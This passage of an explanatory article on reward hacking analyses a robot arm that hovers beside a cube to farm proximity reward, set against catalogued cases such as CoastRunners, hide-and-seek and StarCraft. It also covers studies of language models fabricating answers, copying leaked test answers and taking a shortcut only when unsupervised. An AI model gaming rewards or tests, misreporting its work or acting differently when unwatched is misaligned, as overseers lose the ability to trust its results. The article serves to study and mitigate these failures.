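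Lehman and colleagues describe this as a fix that opened a new loophole. The second measure has the same weakness as measuring a brick's height from its underside. Measuring the height of whichever point is lowest at each moment would have given the tower no reward and the somersault very little.

### Weaknesses in the environment

In a hide-and-seek experiment by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, two teams of agents played in a simulated area with movable walls, boxes and ramps, and the hiders had a head start. The first version of the area had no edge, so the hiders picked up a wall and ran away with it, keeping it between themselves and the seekers forever. The researchers put walls around the area and penalised agents for leaving it. Dharna and colleagues say this case could have gone in either of their groups, since the repair changed both the environment and the reward.

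The agents later found faults in the simulated physics. An agent could push itself along whether or not its feet were on the ground, so seekers climbed onto boxes and "surfed" them to the hiders' shelter. Hiders got rid of ramps by pushing them into a corner at an angle that forced them through the wall.

This group also includes a case from StarCraft. In early experiments without shaping rewards, training seemed to be going well because the agents' reward rose steadily. When the researchers watched the battles, they saw that the agents had run out of the area in which the learning software controlled them. StarCraft's built-in computer player then took over and fought fairly competently. The researchers changed the rules at the boundary so that the built-in player could no longer take over. If they had penalised the agents for leaving instead, Dharna and colleagues would have classified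 the case as a reward exploit.

Removing the shaping reward takes away an arm's incentive to hover, but it doesn't rule out other shortcuts. The StarCraft agents had no intermediate rewards and still found a way to score without learning to fight.

A different kind of weakness appeared when Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent in a learned copy of the shooting game Doom. One neural network compressed each picture from the game, and another predicted what would happen next. A small controller then practised entirely inside these predictions, which often takes much less computation than running the real game. The controller found movements that stopped the predicted monsters from firing, and sometimes its movements made a fireball disappear as it began to form. A policy like this scores highly in the predicted game but fails in the real one, where the monsters do fire. Ha and Schmidhuber then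 made the predictions more random, and so harder to exploit, and a controller trained this way also worked in the real game.

The humanoid robot that moved on its hips hardly counts as a failure. Simulated walking tasks usually end an episode when the robot's torso drops below a set height, but Batra and colleagues deliberately removed this rule to see what would happen. Their method collected many different ways of moving, sorted by how much of the time each foot touched the ground, and they assumed that a gait with no foot contact was impossible. The robot fell over and slid along on its hips, holding its torso and hands in the air.

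Lehman and colleagues describe an evolutionary method that had already found much the same thing with a six-legged robot. When the goal was a gait in which no foot touched the ground, the method flipped the robot onto its back and had it walk on its elbows. They list this among unexpected but valid solutions, not among failures.

Real hardware also has unplanned features. Bird and Layzell evolved an electronic circuit that was supposed to produce a steady signal of 25,000 cycles per second without the capacitors that would normally set its frequency. The circuit scored almost perfectly by acting as a radio and amplifying signals from nearby computers.

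### The arm that grasped with a disabled gripper

One case in Lehman and colleagues' collection is nearly the reverse of hovering. Ecarlat and colleagues used an evolutionary method to find ways for a robot arm to move a small box to as many places on a table as possible. With a working gripper, the arm pushed the box, grasped it and even threw it into a basket. The researchers then disabled the gripper so that it could not open or close, and expected the arm to manage only clumsy pushes.

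The researchers had disabled the command to open the arm's fingers, but an outside force could still push them apart. The arm pushed the box towards its own base, then swept quickly across the table and hit the box, forcing the fingers apart. The box ended up wedged firmly between them, and the arm could carry it to a wide range of positions.

This arm grasped a box even though its designers thought it couldn't, unlike a hovering arm, which doesn't grasp even when its designers think it should. The difference is partly due to what each arm was rewarded for. Ecarlat and colleagues' method kept any behaviour that left the box somewhere new, so waiting beside the box gained nothing after the first time. The method also kept odd behaviours that a search for one best policy might have discarded.

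The collection includes a second simulated arm, which had to reach a point in the air. Moriarty and Miikkulainen were evolving a controller for it when evolution suddenly took five times as long as before. A change to the simulator had disabled the arm's main motor. The arm still reached the target by turning its elbow slowly away and whipping it back, which swung the whole robot round a little each time. A designer who checked only whether the arm reached the target would not have found the disabled motor.

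### The cases side by side

The last column of this table compares the unwanted behaviour with the intended one, under the reward or score in use at the time. Repairs marked "suggested" follow from the flaw, and researchers made the others.

| Case | What earned reward | What the agent did | Flaw | Repair | Did it outscore the intended behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hovering | Closeness to the object, at every step | Stayed beside the object | Waiting pays as well as approaching | Reward progress, or raise the reward for lifting (suggested) | Yes if success ends the episode for a small bonus; often no if lifting goes on paying |
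| Bicycle | Riding towards the goal | Circled near the start | Riding away cost nothing | Deduct reward for riding away (suggested) | Yes, over a long enough ride |
| CoastRunners | Hitting targets | Circled in a lagoon | Targets reappear | Pay for each target once (suggested) | Yes |
| StarCraft shields | Damage to enemies | Let shields recover, then shot them again | Recovery cost nothing | A patch by the designers | Yes |
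| NetHack | Game score | Killed monsters on early levels | Score is a poor measure of progress | None reported | Unclear |
| Pokémon | New-looking screens | Watched water and flowers | Animation counted as new | Stricter test for novelty | Yes, according to Whidden |
| Jumping creatures | Height of the block that started lowest | Fell head first | Turning over raised the block | Measure the lowest point at each moment (suggested) | Yes |
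| Flipped brick | Height of the brick's underside | Turned the brick over | Wrong reference point | Measure the lowest point (suggested) | As much as a lift; probably less than a finished stack |
| Hand before the camera | Human approval | Hid the object from view | One viewpoint, little sense of depth | Visual depth cues | Probably about equal to a grasp |
| Hide-and-seek | Staying hidden | Ran away with a wall | No edge to the area | Walls and a penalty | Yes |
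| StarCraft boundary | Success in battle | Left the controlled area | The built-in player took over | New boundary rules | Yes for unskilled agents; unclear for skilled ones |
| Doom | Score in a learned model | Stopped monsters from firing | Errors in the model | More randomness in the model's predictions | Probably, but only inside the model |
| Humanoid | Fast and varied gaits | Slid on its hips | No limit on torso height | Restore the limit (suggested) | No fair comparison, since the method was looking for variety |
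| Disabled gripper | Moving a box to many places | Forced its fingers open | Fingers could still move under outside force | Hold the fingers shut (suggested) | Yes, it reached more places than pushing would |

The unwanted behaviour clearly scored higher than the intended behaviour in only about half of these cases. Catalogues usually omit what the intended behaviour would have scored, and this isn't obvious for some of the best-known entries, such as the flipped brick.

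### Where hovering belongs

Hovering to collect a proximity reward is the same kind of specification gaming as in the CoastRunners and StarCraft shields cases. In each case, the designers rewarded an intermediate step, and the agent could keep collecting that reward without taking the next step. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives a textbook illustration of the same fault, in which a drone hovers near people to collect a reward for giving them network coverage while its battery runs dangerously low.

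Most of the other cases of this kind depend on something that renews the chance to earn reward. The boat's targets reappear, the StarCraft agents' shields recover, and the bicycle rides away before approaching again. Without that renewal, the exploit stops. A hovering arm can keep earning reward without moving, because the proximity reward is based on the gripper's position. Mathematically, staying still is the shortest possible loop, since the arm returns to the same state at every step and is rewarded each time. A rule against rewarding the same target twice would therefore not prevent hovering unless it also covered reward for staying in one place.

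Hovering also takes very little skill. The boat had to time its turns, and the seekers had to get a box to a ramp, climb onto it and steer it. An arm only has to move its gripper to the cube and stop. Any arm that learns to grasp has to learn to reach the cube anyway, so even a well-designed reward will probably produce some hovering early in training. A designer who finds an arm hovering after a tenth of the planned training can reasonably wait a little. Circling in the lagoon would have been a bad sign at any point, because it isn't a step toward finishing the race.

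Like hovering, some other known exploits are easy. Krčah's towers scored well by standing still. Another entry in Lehman and colleagues' collection describes a program meant to repair faulty code for sorting lists. The tests checked only that the output was in order, so the program made the code return an empty list every time, which counts as sorted.

Hovering doesn't depend on a simulator fault either. The box surfers relied on a quirk of the physics software, and the Doom agent relied on a network's mistakes, so neither trick would have worked in the real version of the task. A proximity reward rewards a real arm for hovering just as it does a simulated one, as long as something measures the distance. More accurate physics might make grasping easier to learn, but it wouldn't change the reward for hovering.

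Stuck hovering fits the catalogues less well because, in the example with MotrixLab's weights, it earned only about 5% as much as a steady lift. If a boat had circled in a lagoon for 5% of the points it could have earned by racing, people would have treated it as a puzzle about the learning algorithm rather than a warning about rewards.

Of the cases in the table, NetHack and the StarCraft boundary are probably the most like stuck hovering, because in both a skilled agent might have scored as much or more by doing what was intended. Closing the StarCraft boundary removed the easy alternative and left the agents with nothing to do but fight. Removing the proximity reward would likewise stop a robot arm from earning reward by hovering, but it would also remove the guidance that brought the gripper to the cube.

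### Striking cases don't give a rate

A catalogue can show that a behaviour is possible and that it isn't peculiar to one algorithm, but not how common it is. Dharna and colleagues draw the second conclusion from the two robots that moved without using their feet. Lehman and colleagues picked 32 of 90 stories because they were good stories, and nobody had submitted experiments in which the fitness function worked. Krakovna's list depends on people noticing something odd and filling in a form.

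This selection probably leaves hovering underrepresented in the catalogues. An arm that stops above a cube is dull to watch and looks like ordinary failure, so its owner is more likely to post a request for help than to submit it to a list of exploits. Neither the small number of hovering robots in the catalogues nor the number of forum threads is therefore good evidence of how common hovering is.

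In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025), Shihab, Akter and Sharma tried to measure how often reward hacking occurs. They trained five algorithms in 15 environments, including Atari games, simulated walking robots and small grid worlds. Three experts labelled 2,156 episodes and found reward hacking in 21.3% of them. The rate was 28.7% in the Atari games and 16.2% for the simulated robots.

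These numbers are weak evidence. The researchers built three of the 15 environments to provoke reward hacking. For the simulated robots, they treated energy efficiency as the true objective, so a robot that ran fast but wasted energy might count as hacking, even though running fast is what most people train these robots to do. The paper also says in one place that the 2,156 labelled episodes were free of hacking, which contradicts its main result.

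Shihab and colleagues also report that frequent rewards reduced hacking by 18.7% compared with sparse ones. Proximity rewards are given at every step, but a frequent reward can still encourage hovering if it rewards the wrong behavior. In the same experiment, rewards that matched the true objective more closely had a larger effect, reducing hacking by 31.2%.

### Measurements from language models

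Most systematic measurements from 2026 concern language models that write code or use software tools. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, built eight settings, each with a loophole. In one, a model must complete a set of written tasks, but the file describing one of them is empty, and the scoring program only checks that every task has an answer in the right format. A model games the specification if it makes up an answer without mentioning the empty file.

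Every leading model they tested exploited the loopholes at least sometimes in most of the eight settings. They also compared four pairs of models where one had received additional reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning. This training raised the rate of gaming by 32% to 170%, with a much steeper rise in coding tasks than in others. All these rates come from settings that offered an easy exploit, so they measure how often models use an available loophole, not how many ordinary tasks contain one.

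How often models hack their rewards depends heavily on how much opportunity they have. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports that making its test environment harder to exploit cut the rate of reward hacking by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7%, which implies a drop from about 6.5% to 0.8%. The models still solved just as many tasks.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five language models in text-based games with planted exploits. For most models and games, the rate at which the models used the exploits rose steadily as the game got harder. Text-based games are very different from a robot arm hovering above a cube, but the break-even calculation would predict the same pattern. As the intended behavior becomes less likely to succeed, the exploit becomes more attractive by comparison, even though its own reward hasn't changed.

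Those tests all used finished models. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports figures from training, where language models earned reward for completing programming tasks. In one early run, models copied the answer from leftover files in 12.33% of all attempts at one group of tasks. These copies made up 42.84% of the attempts that earned any reward. The researchers removed the leaked answers and protected the test files.

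*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how people evaluate language models, warns against applying such rates from one task to another. It cites exploit rates of 0.6% for one model and 13.9% for a related model trained with more reinforcement learning, and says both depend on the test used. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) raises a similar caution about two earlier studies of specification gaming. Both studies found the behaviour, but under special training or particular prompts, so neither established how readily it would appear in normal use.

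The best measurement in robots so far is Luo and colleagues' count of wrong-drawer failures. Nobody has published a similar count for hovering. *EvalSafetyGap* lists what should accompany a trustworthy rate, and most of the list applies to hovering. A study of hovering would have to report whether it counts episodes or whole training runs, how it distinguishes hovering from a failed grasp, how many independent runs it includes, and whether the arm still hovers after someone changes the reward.

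## Whether better learning algorithms cure hovering

An engineer whose robot arm hovers can keep the same reward and try a better learning algorithm, one that explores more widely or learns more from each attempt. This should work if grasping earns more than hovering, as it does with MotrixLab's weights, because the higher reward reinforces lifting once the algorithm finds it. But if hovering earns more, as it did when a single bonus of 100 ended the episode, a better algorithm should make the arm hover more reliably and closer to the cube.

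A higher success rate alone may not show that a better learning algorithm has cured hovering. Suppose an arm earns 0.9 per step beside the cube and a bonus of 10 for a grasp, which ends the episode. The discount factor is 0.99, and the software treats the 100-step limit as a true ending. Grasping at once earns 10, and hovering to the end earns 57.1. The best policy earns 60.4 by hovering for 99 steps and completing the grasp on the last one. An algorithm that found this policy would raise the success rate from zero to 100%, but the arm would still hover for almost the whole episode.

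### Better specification or better exploration

When a task is specified slightly wrong, a very good algorithm may find an intricate solution far from the intended one. A poorer algorithm may miss that solution and end up closer to what the designer wanted. Krakovna and colleagues conclude that specifying a task correctly can become more important as algorithms improve.

Hovering is simple, and poor algorithms find it easily. The argument applies better to the loopholes that remain once an arm can grasp, such as the delayed grasp above or holding a cube just below the required height. An arm has to be fairly skilled to exploit those, so a better algorithm will find them sooner.

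Better exploration does fix some failures. In the maze that Trott and colleagues used, the distance reward was highest at the goal, so it never favoured the dead end. The standard algorithm still got stuck there, but with Sibling Rivalry it escaped. Other exploration methods did worse. A curiosity bonus, which rewards an agent for outcomes it can't yet predict, rarely led to the goal, and a related novelty bonus never did.

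### What makes a reward hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. They distinguish the true reward, which measures what the designer wants, from the proxy, which the algorithm optimises. Write J for a policy's expected return. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ with

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

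That means some change of policy raises the proxy return but lowers the true return. The table applies this to three policies for an arm that earns 0.9 per step beside the cube. The discount factor γ is 0.99, there is no time limit, and the episode ends when the arm receives the bonus.

| Policy | True return | Proxy return, bonus of 10 | Proxy return, bonus of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle, far from the cube | 0 | 0 | 0 |
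| Hover | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| Grasp at once | 1 | 10 | 100 |

With the bonus of 10, switching from grasping to hovering raises the proxy return by 80 and lowers the true return by 1, so the rewards are hackable. With the bonus of 100, no switch among these three policies raises the proxy return while lowering the true return. Switching from idling to hovering raises the proxy return but leaves the true return at 0, which does not make the rewards hackable under the definition.

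Even with the larger bonus, hovering can outscore a clumsier arm that sometimes grasps. An arm that grasps in 45% of episodes and idles in the rest has a true return of 0.45 and a proxy return of 45. An arm that only hovers never grasps anything but has twice that proxy return. A bonus of 9,000 would reduce the problem but not eliminate it, because hovering would still outscore an arm that grasps in fewer than 1% of episodes and earns nothing in the rest.

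Skalse and colleagues proved that almost every proxy has this weakness. If an arm may choose its actions at random, with any probabilities, two rewards are hackable unless they rank all policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same return. The example shows the main idea of the proof for arms that can pick a policy at random at the start of an episode. Under the bonus of 100, hovering has the same proxy return as grasping 90% of the time, but the same true return as grasping 0% of the time. Grasping at any rate in between gives a lower proxy return than hovering and a higher true return. To rule this out, the two percentages must match for every policy, and then both rewards rank all policies in the same order.

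Correct potential-based shaping passes this strict test when the designer adds it to a reward given only for success, because it changes every policy's return by the same amount.

The result still holds for only nearly optimal policies, or only policies that rarely act at random. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the conditions for a theorem by Skalse and colleagues, which stated that a useful unhackable proxy always exists for a finite list of policies. For example, if there are only two policies and their true returns differ, any proxy that distinguishes them ranks them either the same way as the true reward or the opposite way.

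A hackable reward doesn't always lead to hacking, because the algorithm may never learn the bad policy. Foong and colleagues trained a robot hand with a plain proximity reward, which fails the strict test, and the hand still grasped in about 95% of attempts.

The definition also doesn't cover how an arm came to hover. An arm that goes from random movement to hovering without ever grasping starts and ends with a true return of 0, so its true return hasn't fallen. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead calls it reward hacking when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true return than some base policy. Hovering doesn't count if the base policy never grasps, but it would if the base policy were the one Breyer and colleagues trained by imitation, which picked up single objects in 54% of simulated trials.

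Since nearly all proxies are hackable, Skalse and colleagues recommend limiting the available policies or how strongly the algorithm optimises. Breyer and colleagues' simplified task limited the policies by having software control the gripper's descent and closing, so no policy could hover.

### Sudden changes in more capable agents

In early experiments on this question, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on flawed proxy rewards in simulations of traffic, pandemic policy and blood-sugar control, and in the Atari game Riverraid. They varied the size of the agent's network, its training time, the precision of its actions and the noise in its observations. More capable agents often scored higher on the proxy reward but lower on the true reward than weaker ones. According to Skalse and colleagues, optimising the proxy led to reward hacking in five of the study's nine settings.

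Some of the changes were abrupt. In one traffic task, the agent controlled a car joining a motorway. The true reward favoured short journeys, and the proxy favoured a high average speed. An agent with a small network merged, but one with a larger network stopped before merging so that it didn't slow the many cars already on the motorway. This raised the average speed, but the stopped car never completed its journey. Nobody could have predicted this by extrapolating from smaller networks.

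The stopped car resembles a hovering arm, but with the car the intended behaviour came first. The car merged when its network was smaller and stopped once the network was large enough to find that stopping scored better. An arm usually hovers first and grasps later, if at all, so if the reward favours grasping, the arm's abrupt change may be from hovering to lifting.

Recent tests of language models show that larger networks don't always escape a poor strategy. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, trained models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on small grid games that keep a hidden score for the intended behaviour. In a boat race, the models learned to step back and forth over one rewarded tile. At the two largest sizes, this earned about 22 points of visible reward and a hidden score near 0. Driving laps could have earned about 50 visible points, so this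 counts as stuck learning under the test used here for hovering. In another game, the largest model took a shortcut that carries a penalty only when a supervisor is present. It earned about 40 visible points, roughly the maximum, and a hidden score of about 25. A prompt that encouraged exploration only delayed the shortcut, and a bonus for varied output either changed little or ruined the training. The study covered only these games, and some of the largest model's runs ended before training had settled. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, hypothesise that reward hacking worsens as models become more capable.

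### Choosing from more candidate actions

A robot can also optimise harder without more training, by considering more actions before each move. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...*, tested this in simulation with a fixed policy that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. The policy proposed N short sequences of actions, a physics simulator predicted the result of each, and the robot carried out the highest-scoring one. Half the score was for safety and half for progress, such as moving towards the object, grasping it and lifting it. The approach term depended on how much closer the arm moved to the object, so hovering earned nothing from it.

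Khattar and colleagues then put known errors into the simulator that scored the actions. In one version, they shifted the predicted object positions by random amounts, with a standard deviation of 10 cm in each direction. They scored the chosen actions again without the errors and called the result the clean reward. When the robot had to put a red apple on a plate, raising N from 5 to 50 raised the predicted reward steadily but lowered the clean reward.

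A task with a frying pan had the same pattern. Between N = 5 and N = 75, the predicted reward rose from 0.119 to 0.196, and the clean reward fell from 0.004 to −0.001. The robot almost never completed the task, though it succeeded every time with accurate scoring.

Random errors have this effect because the highest-scoring candidate tends to have a favourable error, and the robot selects for error more strongly as it chooses among more candidates. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the largest of 5 averages 1.16 standard deviations above zero, and the largest of 50 averages 2.25.

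On average, though, the extra search helped a little. Across all 60 task cases and three kinds of error, going from 1 candidate to 75 raised the rate of safe completion from 43.8% to 47.0%, compared with 49.8% for accurate scoring. Khattar and colleagues chose their most striking examples after seeing the results, and each is based on few episodes. When the robot's task was to hand over a soda can, completion fell from 5 of 10 episodes with 5 candidates to 1 of 10 with 75. Chance alone would produce a gap that large, in either direction, about one time in seven.

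They also tried choosing at random among the candidates, with better odds for higher scores. When the scoring simulator made the arm respond too weakly to commands, this raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0%. When it made the arm respond too strongly, the figure rose from 47.8% to 52.2%. With errors in the object positions, the gain was only about one percentage point.

None of these measurements is a count of hovering, but a scorer that misplaces an object by 10 cm could easily rank a near miss above a grasp, and a longer list of candidates gives it more near misses to choose from.

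### Screening what the algorithm learns from

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, changed the learning algorithm itself. Their method is for algorithms that store past experiences and learn from them repeatedly. It starts with a set of experiences that contain no exploit, and uses them to train a reward model and an estimate of future return. It then checks new experiences as they arrive:

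1. If the reward is close to what the reward model predicted, the algorithm stores the experience as usual.
2. Otherwise it makes two copies of the agent and trains both for the same number of steps, one with the new experience and one without it.
3. It runs both resulting policies and scores them with the current reward model and return estimate, which stay fixed during the comparison.
4. If the policy trained with the new experience scores lower, the algorithm discards that experience and restarts the episode.

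The copies need a fair amount of training. After a single step, the two policies barely differ, and the check doesn't reliably prevent hacking.

One experiment used Reacher, a simulated arm whose tip has to reach a target. In each 50-step episode, the arm loses reward for its distance from the target and for effort. Opryshko and colleagues added a hidden bonus of 50 for keeping the tip in one small region for 15 steps in a row. An arm that stays 20 cm from its target for a whole episode loses only 10 for distance, so the arm can earn more by hovering in the bonus region than by reaching the target.

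A standard algorithm consistently found the bonus once a target fell inside the region by chance. With the screening, the algorithm rejected those experiences. Over ten training runs, the arms it trained did about as well as arms trained without the bonus. The reward model had already learned that reward decreases with distance from the target, so a policy that kept the arm in the region scored badly for most targets. Training took 135 minutes per run instead of 75.

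A simpler method worked just as well on Reacher. Opryshko and colleagues trained the reward model on the initial experiences, froze it, and let the arm learn from its predictions without screening. This method matched training on the true reward in five of their seven tasks. In one of the others, a grid game with a supervisor who is sometimes absent, it failed badly and the screening did not. The Reacher result therefore supports learning from clean initial data more than it supports the screening.

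If its scores are always within ε of the true return, the method is guaranteed to reject any experience that would lower the true return by more than 2ε and to accept any that would raise it by more than 2ε.

### Screening compared with correcting the reward

Random movement produced clean initial data in Reacher because a randomly moving arm rarely keeps its tip in one place for 15 steps. It wouldn't produce clean data with a proximity reward, because the arm would sometimes pass near the cube. The reward model would then learn that closeness earns reward and score hovering highly. Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge this limit, using the boat in CoastRunners as their example, and recommend the method as a complement to better reward design, including potential-based shaping.

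Screening might even keep a larger bonus from fixing hovering. Suppose the designer has raised the one-off bonus to 100, just enough to make grasping the best policy, but the initial data contain no successful grasp. When the arm first succeeds by luck, the reward model doesn't predict the bonus. By the model's estimate, a policy trained on that success loses as much as 90 in proximity reward and gains nothing, so the algorithm would probably discard the experience. Including some demonstrated grasps in the initial data should prevent this, though nobody has tested it.

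A similar problem came up in their preliminary experiments. When they compared policies over only a few steps, a policy that stayed still and exploited the reward could outscore one that first had to cross a stretch of low reward. Comparing the policies over more steps solved the problem.

For ordinary hovering, correcting the reward is easier. The designer can increase the bonus or reward progress, then check the change by scoring a scripted grasp before training anything. The screening is more useful against sources of reward nobody knew about.

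| Situation | Better exploration or more training | Screening | Correcting the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hovering earns more than grasping | Makes hovering more reliable | Probably accepts hovering | Removes the incentive |
| Grasping earns more, but the arm hasn't found it | May find the grasp | Doesn't help, and may reject early successes | Helps if it makes failed attempts cheaper |
| A hidden bonus, as in Reacher | Makes the exploit easier to find | Rejected the exploit in Reacher | Works once someone has noticed the bonus |

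A designer who can't write the right formula can also repair a flawed one with feedback. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) includes a proof that the best policy under its repaired reward has at least as high a true return as a chosen reference policy. If the true reward counts successful grasps and the reference policy grasps in half its attempts, the best policy must grasp at least as often, but if the reference policy never grasps, a hovering arm also satisfies the guarantee.
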